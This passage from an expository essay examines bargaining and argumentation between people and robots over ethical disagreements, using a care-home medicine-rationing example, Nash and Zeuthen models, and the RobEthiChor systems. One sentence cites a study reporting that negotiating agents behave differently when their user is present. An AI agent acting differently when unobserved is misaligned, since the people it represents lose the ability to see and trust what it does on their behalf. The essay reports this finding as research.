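Requiring each side to know the other's scores is also demanding. Zheng, Dai and colleagues designed a method of generating offers for parties who know nothing about each other's scores, and proved that the offers converge. In simulations on randomly generated problems, the results came close to the Nash solution. But the method is for negotiations with several adjustable terms, and the medicine example has only three fixed plans.

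Parties can also lie about their scores or their circumstances. In one of Endriss's examples, two postal workers, Ann and Bob, both have letters for the same two addresses and want to split the trips. Whoever takes the nearer address saves 4 units of walking and the other saves 2, so if both are honest, each saves 3 on average. If Bob hides his letter for the nearer address, the product rule always assigns him that trip. He saves 4, Ann saves 2, and he can still deliver the hidden letter.

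The nurse could do something similar by reporting a score of 2 for both MIXED and LOTTERY. The products would then be 18, 12 and 16, and URGENCY would win. The nurse's true score for MIXED is 7, so the nurse would be presenting an acceptable compromise as almost intolerable. The robot cannot check the nurse's scores, although a technician might be able to inspect the robot's.

A third party makes agreement less certain, because it is no longer obvious what counts as a concession. Endriss compares seven definitions. Under one natural definition, a concession is a new proposal that is better for at least one other party and worse for none of the others. Suppose a relative of the third-sickest patient joins the talks and supports URGENCY. MIXED is the worst of the three plans for that patient, so the nurse and the robot can no longer offer it as a concession. The relative cannot offer it either,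 because the nurse prefers URGENCY. The only concession left is for the robot to accept URGENCY.

Endriss proves that, under this definition, a group can reach a point where nobody can make a concession. The group avoids this if a new proposal only has to raise the total of the other parties' scores. But no single party can check that total, and it is meaningful only if the parties score on the same scale.

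### The power to let talks fail

So far both parties have given no agreement a score of 0. A robot might score it higher without anyone intending this, because if its rules cover only its own actions, leaving the doses in the cupboard breaks none of them. The table shows the products for different robot scores for no agreement, with the nurse's score kept at 0.

| Robot's score for no agreement | URGENCY | MIXED | LOTTERY | Result |
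|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 × 2 = 18 | 7 × 6 = 42 | 3 × 8 = 24 | MIXED |
| 5 | Unacceptable | 7 × 1 = 7 | 3 × 3 = 9 | LOTTERY |
| 9 | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Deadlock |

If the robot scores no agreement at 5, it prefers that to URGENCY, so URGENCY drops out. The nurse starts from MIXED with a ratio of 4/7, and the robot starts from LOTTERY with a ratio of 2/3. Because the nurse's ratio is lower, the nurse concedes, and Zeuthen's steps again lead to the same plan as the product, LOTTERY. Among the three plans, MIXED wins when the robot's score for no agreement is below 4.5, and LOTTERY wins when it is between 4.5 and 8. Above 8, the robot prefers no agreement to every plan.

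The robot scores the three plans the same in every row, and it gets its favourite in the second row only because it minds deadlock less. The nurse can likewise get a worse plan by minding deadlock more. Suppose the robot again scores no agreement at 0, but the nurse is so distressed at the thought of six untreated patients that the nurse scores it at −10. The nurse's gains become 19, 17 and 13, and the products 38, 102 and 104. LOTTERY now wins, so caring more about the patients has left the nurse with the plan that the nurse thinks serves them worst.

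This is more troubling than it would be in a negotiation between two firms, where each loses a deal if they fail to agree. If the nurse and the robot fail to agree, the patients go without the drug, and the negotiator with more power may be the one that gives that outcome less weight.

Negotiators can also threaten to leave. *Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining* (Dias and Vetschera, 2019) notes that in the original form of Zeuthen's model, the party whose decision is analysed can only accept or make a counter-offer, while the opponent can only accept or quit. In a care home either side might walk away, so an adviser to the nurse should consider both possibilities.

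The home can change this balance of power by changing its fallback rule, which decides what happens after a deadlock. The rule affects the negotiation even if nobody ever uses it. If the fallback is LOTTERY, failure is worth 8 to the robot, which then has no reason to accept anything else. If it is URGENCY, the nurse has no reason to concede. A coin toss between the two would be worth 6 to the nurse and 5 to the robot. MIXED would then be the only plan that both prefer to the fallback, by one point each.

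### Why ethical positions resist scoring

Nash's theory assumes that if someone ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to them as B. An absolute prohibition breaks this assumption. A nurse who thinks it is forbidden to leave sick patients to chance might refuse any gamble that could lead to LOTTERY, however small the risk, and no ordinary score can represent that refusal.

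A program can handle prohibitions by removing forbidden options before bargaining starts, much as Caesar's first check does. If the robot's rules forbid only URGENCY, MIXED still wins. But if the nurse also regards any random choice among the patients as forbidden, URGENCY is the only plan the nurse can accept. That leaves no plan both can accept, so deadlock is certain.

A prohibition can also give the robot bargaining power. If the robot's rules exclude both URGENCY and MIXED, the nurse must choose between LOTTERY, worth 3, and nothing. A nurse who follows the scores will take LOTTERY. The robot's maker could therefore win a dispute in advance by writing a stricter rule, even without a good ethical reason.

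The parties' scores also have no common unit, so a 9 from the nurse and an 8 from the robot do not show which of them cares more. The Nash product can be calculated without this comparison, but it therefore cannot reflect who has more at stake. Suppose the six patients bargain among themselves, and each scores a plan by their own chance of a dose. URGENCY has a product of 0, because two patients have no chance. MIXED has a product of 1/16, or about 0.063, and LOTTERY wins with (2/3)⁶, or about 0.088.

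Now suppose the two sickest patients would die without the drug and the other four would only be uncomfortable. Multiplying the sickest patients' scores by a thousand increases all three products by the same factor, so LOTTERY still wins. Giving weight to the danger of death requires comparing one patient's loss with another's. The nurse and the robot disagree about how much weight it should have, so the formula cannot settle their dispute without assuming an answer to it.

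### What happens when someone offers money for a principle

Psychologists call something a protected value or sacred value if people refuse to trade it for money or other ordinary goods. Bargaining theory predicts that a larger payment should make any deal easier to accept. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested this with 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. They distinguished "moral absolutists", who ruled out a compromise whatever the benefit, from people who opposed it but might accept it for a great enough benefit. Absolutists made up 46% of the settlers and 54% of the students.

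The researchers randomly assigned each participant to respond to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment with settlers, the basic version required Israel to give up 99% of the West Bank. In the second version, the United States would also pay Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years. The third version replaced this payment with a Palestinian concession, giving up the claim to a right of return, which is sacred to Palestinians. This concession was meant to be purely symbolic, since even the basic deal stated that Israel would take in no refugees.

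As the theory predicts, non-absolutists opposed the deal less when it came with money or another material benefit, but absolutists became angrier and expressed more support for violent opposition. This happened among settlers, refugees and students. Scott Atran (Library of Social Science, 2018) reports that material offers can also backfire in this way among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians.

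These experiments measured reactions to imaginary deals in a violent conflict, and a disagreement about medicine in a care home is much milder. Still, the experiments suggest that a manager who offers the nurse a bonus or a free weekend for accepting LOTTERY may make agreement harder if the nurse sees treating the sickest first as a moral duty.

Moral conviction also affects how people treat those who disagree with them. *Interpersonal Consequences of Moral Judgments about Others* (Bauman and Helzer, 2023) describes an experiment that Skitka, Bauman and Sargis published in 2005. Students expected to meet another student who, the experimenter told them, strongly supported abortion rights. The experimenter asked each participant to set out a chair, then measured its distance from a chair holding the other student's bag and jacket. Opponents of abortion placed their chairs further away if they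 had stronger moral convictions on the issue, while supporters with stronger convictions placed theirs closer. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for other measures of attitude strength.

In surveys from the same research, people with stronger moral convictions were also less comfortable having someone who disagreed with them as a friend, colleague, shopkeeper or doctor. This could matter in a divided care team, because people who avoid one another have fewer chances to find an acceptable compromise. According to *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021), people with stronger convictions also tend to resist procedural solutions, so some members of a divided team may object to a vote as well as to the proposals being voted on.

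Other scholars doubt that any value is beyond trade. Gibson, in *Making Sense of the Sacred*, quotes the psychologist Leigh Thompson, who wrote in 1998 that everyone "has their price". Thompson later worked on an experiment that supports a weaker version of this claim. Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009), in *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations*, had 212 business students negotiate in pairs over logging on land that a Native American tribe held sacred. Before the talks, some students wrote as passionately as they could about the principles at stake, while others planned their approach. The researchers also led both members of each pair to believe either that they would probably win in court if the talks failed or that they would probably lose.

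When both sides had good prospects in court, 21% of the pairs who had focused on principles failed to agree, compared with 4% of the other pairs. When both had poor prospects, all the pairs who had focused on principles agreed, while 8% of the other pairs failed to, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tenbrunsel and colleagues call such issues "pseudo-sacred" because people who treat them as matters of principle still compromise when their prospects without a deal are poor.

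The evidence is thin, since the gap between 21% and 4% comes from only about five failed negotiations compared with one. The students were also playing assigned roles, whereas the absolutists in the study by Ginges and colleagues were defending their own convictions. But the result fits the calculation in the medicine example, where the party that can tolerate deadlock holds out. Neither the nurse nor the robot goes without the drug if talks fail, so both may find it easy to hold to their principles.

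### Concessions that do not put a price on the principle

Adding issues to the talks can make agreement easier. In an example from Nash, Bill and Jack barter their belongings. Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill but only 1 to Jack, and Bill's book is worth 4 to Jack but only 2 to Bill. When they can trade several items at once, the best bargain leaves Bill 12 points better off and Jack 5.

In the medicine example, the robot might offer to monitor every untreated patient and to put the sickest first when the next delivery arrives. If this raised the nurse's score for LOTTERY from 3 to 6 and left the robot's at 8, the product would rise to 48 and LOTTERY would beat MIXED. Such an offer is less likely to cause offence than a bonus, because it concerns the patients' welfare. Ginges and colleagues note that people in earlier laboratory studies could often accept trading one sacred value for another,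 even when they were outraged by trading one for money.

The parties can also invent new options. For example, they might hold a weighted draw that gives each of the two sickest patients a 90% chance of a dose, the next two 70% and the last two 40%. These chances add up to four doses. Compared with MIXED, this plan raises the chance for the third and fourth sickest patients from 50% to 70% but lowers it for everyone else. If the nurse and the robot each scored the plan at 7, the product would be 49, also higher than MIXED's. Whether the robot could accept the plan would depend on whether its rules require equal chances or only a random choice.

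The symbolic concessions in the peace experiments worked better than money. When the other side gave up something it held sacred, the odds that absolutist students would express intense anger and disgust fell by about half, and the odds that settlers would intensely support a violent response fell by three quarters. Participants did not think these deals were any more likely to succeed in practice, so the concession itself seems to have mattered to them.

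It is less clear how a robot could make such a concession. If a symbolic concession works because the side making it gives up something it values, a robot's apology may mean very little. The people responsible for the robot are better placed to make one. The home's manager could acknowledge that the nurse's duty to the sickest is legitimate, and record the nurse's objection even if LOTTERY goes ahead.

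Gibson lists other tactics that negotiators use in deep conflicts over values, such as focusing on tangible issues, encouraging mutual tolerance and, when nothing is urgent, postponing the hardest question.

### Why the parties cannot average their opinions

Another family of models reaches consensus without any offers or refusals. In a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each agent's opinion is a number, and in every round the agent replaces it with a weighted average of its own number and the others':

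new opinion of agent i = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the agents' current opinions, and the weights, which add up to 1, represent how much agent i relies on each agent. If all agents give some weight to their own opinions and every agent can influence every other, directly or through intermediaries, the opinions converge on a single value. Engineers use rules like this to help groups of robots or sensors reach a common estimate.

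Averaging makes sense when the agents are uncertain about the same quantity. If the nurse rates the severity of a patient's illness at 8 and the robot rates it at 6, equal weights bring both to 7 after one round, which may be more accurate than either rating. But their dispute is about which patient to treat, and the patients' numbers are only labels. If the nurse wants to give the last dose to patient three and the robot wants to give it to patient five, the average is patient four, whom neither proposed. They can't split the dose either, because each patient needs a whole one.

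They could average each patient's chance of treatment. Halfway between URGENCY and LOTTERY, the four sickest patients would each have a 5/6 chance and the other two a 1/3 chance. In practice this is the coin toss between the two plans, which both parties like less than MIXED. A nurse who favours URGENCY would also object that it leaves the choice partly to chance.

Averaging models also assume that agents are willing to change their opinions. If the robot considers only its own opinion and stays at 6, while the nurse weights both opinions equally, the nurse's rating goes from 8 to 7, then to 6.5 and 6.25, approaching 6. The result counts as consensus in the model, although the robot has given the nurse no reason to change.

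## Robots that negotiate from their users' ethical preferences

Two robots can also reach agreement without changing anyone's values, by exchanging information about the people they represent. In RobEthiChor, which Memon and colleagues built for pairs of robots that each serve one user, the first robot tells the second about its user's circumstances. The second robot weighs both users' circumstances by its own user's ethical preferences and gives way if the first user's count for more.

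The idea dates from a short 2023 paper, *Don't You Agree with My Ethics? Let's Negotiate!*, in which Memon, Scoccia and colleagues imagined two self-driving cars, each carrying a passenger with an emergency, competing for the nearest parking space at a hospital. The cars obey traffic law and negotiate only about soft ethics, such as whether a passenger would let somebody in greater need park first. The plan treated a passenger's principles as preferences rather than absolute vetoes, so a car with no fully acceptable option would choose the one that broke the least important principles.

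RobEthiChor implements this plan as software for real robots. It starts a negotiation only when two robots need the same resource, such as an elevator, a narrow corridor or a charging station, and one must use it first.

### Grades, conditions and the rule for giving way

Each user fills in an ethical profile through an app by grading dispositions, such as "give precedence to elderly people", usually from 1 to 5. A user can grade the same disposition differently in different places. In the worked example, Alice grades precedence for injured people at 3 in an airport and 4 in a hospital.

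The user also reports a status, which is a list of true-or-false conditions such as being injured, elderly or late for a flight. Each true condition activates a matching disposition. To score a person's claim to go first, a robot adds up the grades of the dispositions that the claim activates.

When one robot makes an offer, it asks to go first and discloses one or more of its user's conditions. The robot that receives the offer calculates

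U = score of the sender's disclosed conditions − score of the receiver's user's own conditions

and accepts only if U is greater than zero. Both scores use the grades of the receiver's user. Alice's robot therefore judges Bob's claim by Alice's values and never sees Bob's grades. Alice's grades also apply to Alice, so if she gives great weight to injuries, a stranger's injury counts for as much as her own.

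The robots take turns making offers. Each robot discloses one condition in its first offer and adds another on each later turn, starting with those its user grades highest. The receiving robot compares each offer, even the partial first one, with all the information it has about its own user. A robot with no conditions left to disclose sends an empty offer and continues to receive offers. If both run out of conditions, they stop without agreement and a default rule applies, such as first come, first served.

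In this procedure, the robots exchange offers and counter-offers but make no concessions of the kind Zeuthen described. Their standard for accepting never drops, and neither gives way to avoid deadlock. Alice's robot accepts only when Alice's own grades favour Bob's claim. The agreement therefore does not reward the side that can better tolerate failure, as a bargain often does, but it can be no better than the grades and reported conditions it is based on.

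### The elevator, offer by offer

In Memon and colleagues' main example, Alice and Bob are travelling through an airport in wheelchairs guided by robots, and the elevator has room for only one of them. Alice is an athlete with an injured leg. Bob is elderly and his flight is about to board. Alice grades the priority of elderly people at 2, injured people at 3 and people in a boarding emergency at 5.

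| Offer | Score by the receiver's grades | Receiver's own claim | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's robot: elderly | 2 | 4 | Alice's robot refuses (U = −2) |
| Alice's robot: injured | Not stated | Not stated | Bob's robot refuses |
| Bob's robot: elderly and in a boarding emergency | 2 + 5 = 7 | 4 | Alice's robot accepts (U = 3) |

Bob takes the elevator, and Alice waits or looks for another one.

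The figure of 4 for Alice's own claim does not match her published grades. Her injury is worth 3, but her profile has no grade for her anxiety condition, which the example calls crowd anxiety in one place and flight anxiety in another. Her claim scores 4 if the anxiety is worth 1. If it is worth nothing, her claim scores 3 and the two values of U become −1 and 4, but the decisions stay the same. Memon and colleagues give no separate grades for Bob in this example, so readers cannot check his robot's refusal.

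If Bob's robot had mentioned the boarding emergency first, the emergency's score of 5 would have beaten Alice's 4, and her robot would have accepted without Bob's robot revealing that he was elderly. But Bob's robot does not have access to Alice's grades, so it cannot pick the condition that would lead her robot to accept soonest.

Memon and colleagues also describe the two robots meeting in a narrow hospital corridor. There Bob's profile puts an injured person's medical needs before his own, so Alice goes first.

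### Tests with ten invented users

To test the system, Memon and colleagues invented ten personas, each with a short biography, an ethical profile and a status for both the airport and the hospital. The profiles drew on 17 dispositions and the statuses on 27 conditions. Two small wheeled robots negotiated four times for each of the 45 possible pairs of personas, for a total of 180 runs in each place.

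| | Runs with agreement | Pairs with agreement | Pairs without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | 140 of 180 (77.8%) | 35 of 45 | 10 |
| Hospital | 132 of 180 (73.3%) | 33 of 45 | 12 |

Counting pairs is a better measure of how often people's values allow agreement than counting negotiations. Repeating a negotiation always gave the same result, whichever robot represented which user and whichever robot spoke first, so repetition shows only that the software is consistent. Even the 45 pairs are not independent, because each persona appears in nine of them. One unusually stubborn persona could cause up to nine failures.

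Before the runs, two researchers independently worked out the expected result for each pair by hand. The robots' results matched theirs every time, including the expected failures. This confirms that the software applies its rule correctly, but not that the rule picks the right person, because the researchers derived the expected results from the same profiles and statuses.

For 16 of the 45 pairs, the result in the hospital differed from the result in the airport. A profile that a user fills in once and uses in every setting would not account for these differences.

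Negotiation was fast, taking 0.67 seconds on average and never much more than one second. Memon and colleagues also generated random users with far longer profiles. With 100 dispositions, all active, the robots needed 11.5 seconds on average, but no persona had more than eight active conditions. Negotiation time depended mainly on the number of messages and roughly halved when the negotiating software ran on an external computer.

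### Why the other pairs could not agree

Memon and colleagues publish the full grades of two personas, again named Alice and Bob, who have more conditions than the travellers in the elevator example. At the airport, this Alice is injured, pregnant, in need of prenatal care and stressed by crowds. Bob is elderly, has health problems related to age, is rushing to a flight and is not a native speaker. Matching each condition to the disposition that most plainly covers it gives the following totals:

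| Place | Whose grades | Alice's claim | Bob's claim | Does this user's robot give way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Alice's | 13 | 10 | No |
| Airport | Bob's | 9 | 14 | No |
| Hospital | Alice's | 17 | 16 | No |
| Hospital | Bob's | 14 | 13 | Yes |

These totals reproduce the reported results, with deadlock at the airport and precedence for Alice in the hospital.

More rounds of negotiation could not have helped at the airport, because both robots had already made their strongest offer by disclosing every condition. Each condition that a robot discloses either adds to its user's claim or leaves it unchanged. The deadlock could end only if somebody's grades or circumstances changed, or if the robots used a different rule for accepting offers.

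Memon and colleagues suggest one such rule for future versions, in which a robot would accept a lower score as a deadline approached. Alice's robot could then accept Bob's claim even though it falls three points short. This would produce more agreements, but robots would again make concessions to avoid a failed negotiation, so users could no longer assume that their robot had conceded because of the user's values.

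The hospital agreement depends on a single point in one of Bob's grades. If he had graded precedence for elderly people at 2 there instead of 1, the two claims would have tied at 14, and the pair would have deadlocked because a tie counts as a refusal. Few people could confidently say whether their concern for the elderly is a 1 or a 2. Memon and colleagues acknowledge that the short scale may have lowered the agreement rate by keeping scores close together.

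The opposite problem arises when both users are generous. Suppose an injured user grades the elderly at 4 and the injured at 2, while an elderly user grades the injured at 4 and the elderly at 2. Each robot is ready to give way to the other, and each user has only one condition to disclose. Whichever robot speaks first makes an offer that the other accepts, so its user goes first only because it spoke first. The starting order never changed a result in the tests, but the rule does not prevent it from doing so.

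### What the robots reveal

Disclosing conditions one at a time is meant to protect privacy, since the remaining conditions stay private if an early offer succeeds. The profiles never leave the robots, users may withhold any condition, and each robot deletes the other side's offers after the negotiation.

Users' privacy is least protected when their claims are close. In the hospital, Alice's claim beats Bob's only after her robot has disclosed all five of her conditions there, including her pregnancy and emotional distress. If any one were missing, she would at best tie. In a deadlock, each robot has disclosed everything its user allowed. At the airport, Alice's robot would have told Bob's robot about her pregnancy without gaining her any priority.

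Withholding information can also weaken a user's claim. If Alice didn't disclose her pregnancy and need for prenatal care, her hospital claim would fall from 14 to 7 by Bob's grades, and his robot would refuse it. People with stigmatized conditions may have to choose between revealing them and waiting. In a care home, residents who know one another would face this choice repeatedly, and a staff member who had seen the screen could still remember it after the robot deleted its records.

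### One robot that represents both sides

RobEthiChor assumes that each user has their own robot. Reichert and colleagues adapted it for a single robot that several people want to use at once, which is closer to what happens in a small care home. In their method, called self-negotiation, the robot builds an offer from one user's status and scores it with the other user's profile, then swaps the two users' roles.

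In one example, a robot in a shopping mall is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom, when Bob, who is elderly, asks for the pharmacy. Because Bob is interrupting, his side makes the first offer. Alice grades elderly people at 2, people with a small child at 4 and urgent cases at 3. By her grades, Bob's claim scores 2 and hers scores 7, so her side refuses. Her side then mentions the child. Bob grades people with a small child at 5 and elderly people at 4, so his side accepts. The robot continues to the bathroom without having used Alice's urgency in an offer.

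The order in which conditions are revealed could matter here. Bob grades urgency at only 3, so his side would have refused if the robot had mentioned it before the child. Under the rule as Reichert and colleagues state it, a side that refuses and has no more conditions to reveal quits. Bob's side would therefore have ended the talks before hearing about the child, even though Alice's full claim outscores his 8 to 4 by his own grades. RobEthiChor avoids this by allowing empty offers, which let a robot keep listening.

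A robot that holds both users' profiles and statuses could make the two comparisons at once and announce the result without negotiating. Reichert and colleagues prefer the step-by-step version because it leaves a record of offers and refusals that can explain the decision. It also keeps each user's conditions hidden from the other. Both people must still trust one machine with all their data. The software keeps their data in separate components and deletes each person's data when the robot no longer needs it.

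The evaluation used ten fictional users, six dispositions and a simulated robot. Each of the 45 pairs of users negotiated twice, swapping the roles of current user and interrupter, and all 90 results matched the ones the researchers had worked out by hand. Swapping roles never changed the result, so the 90 cases amount to 45 distinct comparisons. Reichert and colleagues do not report how many negotiations ended without agreement, so their results cannot be compared with RobEthiChor's rates. Each decision took about 1 to 1.6 seconds, roughly one second of which was spent starting the components for the interrupting user.

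Some of the longer tests gave both users every possible condition, so their claims were identical no matter whose grades were used. Every comparison therefore ended in a tie, and agreement was impossible. Two users in an airport will rarely have identical conditions, but residents of the same care home may have nearly identical ones.

The framework also assumes that the robot can interrupt any task. A robot halfway through lifting a resident out of bed cannot leave to fetch someone's medicine, whatever the two profiles contain. Reichert and colleagues say that a real system would need to model which tasks it can safely interrupt.

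### What the sums leave out

Adding up grades makes the decision easy to calculate and check, but it lets several minor claims outweigh a serious one. In the elevator example, Alice's grades give an elderly, injured traveller with a pet 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 points and a traveller with a boarding emergency 5. Alice gave emergencies her highest grade and may not have intended a pet to help outweigh one.

The sum also depends on how the designers divide people's circumstances into dispositions. Being elderly and having age-related health problems overlap heavily, but they activate two separate dispositions and so count twice. A designer who split "injured" into "in pain" and "unable to walk" could double its weight without asking any user. Reichert and colleagues warn that designers may build in their own ethical beliefs when they choose the dispositions, and suggest involving ethicists and groups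 of users.

Conditions also do not come in degrees. Bob has some leg pain from a mild fall, so his hospital status includes an injury, and that injury counts exactly as much as Alice's more serious leg injury. The designers could add conditions such as "severely injured", but they would then have to decide how serious an injury must be to count as severe.

Memon and colleagues describe their formula as utilitarian, since it compares the consequences of actions by adding up values. It is an unusual form of utilitarianism because the values measure how much one user thinks a condition should count, rather than the benefit or harm to the people concerned. If Bob would miss his only chance to see a dying relative, the formula records only "boarding emergency".

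### From one elevator to four doses

The medicine example shows that the method is far from a general way of settling ethical disagreements. Suppose each of the six patients has a robot, and two of these robots negotiate over the last dose. If the only relevant condition is "needs the drug tonight", which is true of both patients, their claims tie and the robots deadlock. If the designers add the condition "severely ill", the less ill patient's robot will give way whenever that patient grades severe illness above zero and the other conditions cancel out. This result resembles URGENCY, and it follows from the less ill patient's own stated values.

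A patient who believed in LOTTERY could not express that view, because drawing lots is not an option in the tests. All 17 dispositions concern giving precedence to somebody, and every offer asks for one person to go first. The profile can record disagreement about which needs matter most, but not about whether need should decide at all, which is what the nurse and the robot disagree about.

The robots also had nothing to trade. An offer can contain several tasks, but in the tests the only issue was who would use one thing first, so Alice's robot could not let Bob take the elevator in return for priority at the next one. The stakes are lower too, because whoever loses the elevator gets it a few minutes later, while a patient who loses the last dose goes without.

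RobEthiChor handles only two parties. Reichert and colleagues propose to deal with larger groups by running several two-sided negotiations and combining the results, but they have not designed the rule for combining them. Pairwise agreements can contradict one another, as in this invented case with three users who each have one condition:

| User | Grade for elderly | Grade for injured | Grade for pregnant | Gives way to |
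|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly | 2 | 3 | 1 | Injured user |
| Injured | 1 | 2 | 3 | Pregnant user |
| Pregnant | 3 | 1 | 2 | Elderly user |

Every pair agrees on who should take the elevator first, but the three agreements form a circle: the injured user goes before the elderly user, the elderly user before the pregnant user, and the pregnant user before the injured user. Whoever goes first, the group breaks one of these agreements. Six patients form 15 pairs, which creates many more opportunities for such circles.

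### False claims and selfish profiles

Both systems rely on people to report their conditions truthfully. At the airport, Bob's claim scores 10 by Alice's grades and hers scores 13. Alice grades disabled people, including those with hearing impairments, at 4. If Bob falsely reported that he was hard of hearing, his claim would rise to 14 and Alice's robot would give way, ending the deadlock in his favor.

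Reichert and colleagues limit such lies by checking some claims. A robot can scan a boarding pass to confirm that somebody is late and infer other conditions from its sensors. They assume a cooperative setting for everything else and leave deliberate deception to future work. A care home could verify many conditions against its medical records, but giving robots the access they need would weaken the privacy that gradual disclosure is supposed to protect.

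Users can also gain priority without lying about their condition. A user's profile determines when their own robot gives way, but not how the other robot scores their claim. Somebody who wants only to go first would therefore do best to grade their own conditions at 5 and everything else at 0. Another person's claim could then at best tie with theirs, so their robot would either win or fall back on the default rule. Users who sincerely want to let others go first would keep giving way, often to people who never do the same. If everybody adopted a selfish profile, every negotiation would end in deadlock and the default rule would always apply.

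The tests cannot show how common this would be, because researchers wrote all the profiles. Memon and colleagues acknowledge the lack of profiles from real people and plan studies with users. Those studies would need to record what people enter at the start and whether they change their grades after losing a few times.

### Negotiating about values while a system runs

The robots described so far use fixed profiles to choose between two people. Autili and colleagues, who include three of RobEthiChor's designers, want systems that can also update people's recorded preferences and balance different kinds of value during operation. Their example is a drone that monitors the environment. Flying more often, within the limits of aviation law, gives better data but disturbs wildlife and intrudes on nearby residents. The acceptable balance may change with the season or local opinion.

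Under this proposal, designers would write "ethical meta-requirements", which specify how the system learns people's preferences, updates them, detects conflicts and stays within the law. The drone would then negotiate among its operators, residents and conservation agencies as conditions changed, and keep records that an auditor could inspect.

RobEthiChor reaches its decisions by collapsing values into a single score. Autili and colleagues want negotiation over privacy, fairness and sustainability to avoid this, because such values may have no common measure. Without a single score, a robot needs another way to determine when an offer is good enough. Their programme is a research agenda with no working system, and they list this problem among its open questions, together with how to guarantee that talks converge and how to update preferences without letting people manipulate them.

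In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) propose doing much of the negotiation at the design stage. They translate values such as privacy into rules of the form "when this happens, do that, unless". A program then searches for situations in which the rules conflict. For example, a rule to alert a caregiver when a patient is at high risk can conflict with a rule to respect the patient's request for privacy. People negotiate a solution before the conflict occurs in use, and they can step in later if the system meets one it cannot resolve.

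They tried this on a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. The program found that if a patient withdrew consent to full monitoring while the sensors were tracking them outdoors, one rule would require the tracking to stop and another would require it to continue. Two experts in software requirements discussed the problem with the network's engineer, who objected that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function. The three agreed to anonymise the data and change how the sensors transmit it, and they removed the rule that had blocked outdoor tracking.

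In a care home, a search of this kind could reveal that a rule to treat the sickest first and a rule to draw lots will conflict whenever medicine runs short. The home could then deal with the conflict before a shortage, with the doctor present. But the sensor case shows that an agreement can easily leave out the person it concerns. The patient had withdrawn consent, yet the three participants, none of them a patient, agreed that the sensors would keep collecting data.

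### People who are represented but absent

Alice and Bob do not take part in their robots' negotiation either. Memon and colleagues suggest that people might want this because they may speak different languages, feel shy about their health or sit in separate vehicles. The design also lets users take back control and talk to each other directly, but the negotiation lasts less than a second, so they have no time to intervene. In practice, users can influence it only through the profile and the list of conditions.

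A user's absence may matter more when the agent has some freedom in how it negotiates. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) examines how a user's presence changes the way agents negotiate for them, and warns that the misaligned behaviour it identifies could cause harm in real use. RobEthiChor's fixed formula gives the same answer whether or not the user is present. This consistency is an advantage, but the formula will also apply a grade that the user would have corrected after hearing the other person's story.

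Some of the people affected have no representative, such as a third traveller who may be waiting for the same elevator, or a nurse who may have to look after the resident whose robot gave way. Autili and colleagues argue that choosing who takes part, how others represent them and what information they must disclose is an ethical matter and affects whether the outcome is legitimate. In the medicine example, a resident with advanced dementia might be unable to fill in a profile. A relative or the home would have to choose the grades, and the robot would give way or refuse to based on values the resident may never have held.

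## Settling a disagreement by argument

If the robot's records list the sickest patient as allergic to the drug, the nurse may persuade the robot to accept URGENCY by showing that the record is wrong. Conceding something else cannot work, because no concession makes the dose safe. Unlike an offer, which changes what a party gets from an agreement, an argument can change what the party believes and therefore which options it can accept.

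*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) recommends inquiry when facts are uncertain, deliberation when proposals compete and, in some cases, negotiation when interests conflict. It also warns that combining several people's positions into a single recommendation can hide whose priorities prevailed.

### Offers with reasons attached

In *Argument-based Multi-Issue Negotiation* (2025), Fossey, Mailly and Moraitis combine bargaining with argument. Their example is a buyer and a seller who must agree on a car's colour, price and delivery date. Each is a program with a set of beliefs, which may include ethical or legal rules, and scores for the possible terms. Every offer comes with an argument for each of its terms. The receiving program accepts only if its own beliefs support the terms and the offer's score meets a threshold, which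 falls over time. If the score is high enough but its beliefs don't support the terms, it sends back its reasons, and the other program takes them into account in its next offer.

Fossey and colleagues ran 100 simulated negotiations over two issues and 100 over three. They compared the results with those of programs that exchanged only offers.

| | Two issues | Three issues |
|---|---|---|
| Offers alone: agreements | 94% | 100% |
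| Offers alone: agreements that fit both sides' beliefs | 40% | 29% |
| Offers with arguments: agreements | 67% | 64% |

Programs that exchanged only offers agreed more often than programs that argued, but more than half of their agreements conflicted with a belief that one side held. The arguing programs were designed to reject such deals, so all their agreements fit both sides' beliefs. They also reached more such agreements than the offer-only programs did, because an argument can remove an objection that would otherwise rule out a deal. But the beliefs were artificial, and an agreement that fits both sides' beliefs can still be bad if those beliefs are false.

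### Argument graphs

Programs need a method for working out which arguments survive when people raise objections, and objections to the objections. The standard method, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, uses an argument graph. Each argument is a point in the graph, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first argument attacks the second. Three arguments about the sickest patient in the medicine example, patient one, show how it works:

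- A: Give patient one a dose, because patient one is the sickest.
- B: Patient one is allergic to the drug, so a dose would do harm.
- C: The allergy entry belongs to another resident with the same name.

B attacks A. If these are the only two arguments, B is acceptable because nothing attacks it, and A is not. If the nurse then discovers C, which defends A by attacking B, A becomes acceptable again, even though C adds no new reason to treat patient one.

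*Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020) defines the terms used in this reasoning. A set of arguments is conflict-free if none of its members attacks another. It is admissible if it is conflict-free and attacks every argument that attacks one of its members. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. It represents a position that someone could hold consistently and defend against every objection in the graph. With all three arguments present, the only preferred extension is A and C together, but without C, it is B alone.

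Now suppose that the allergy is real. Patient one drops out, which leaves five patients for four doses. URGENCY would leave out only the least sick patient, while LOTTERY would give each of the five a 4/5 chance. Two more arguments enter the graph:

- U: Choose by need, because the sickest have the strongest claim.
- L: Draw lots, because everyone who needs the drug has an equal claim.

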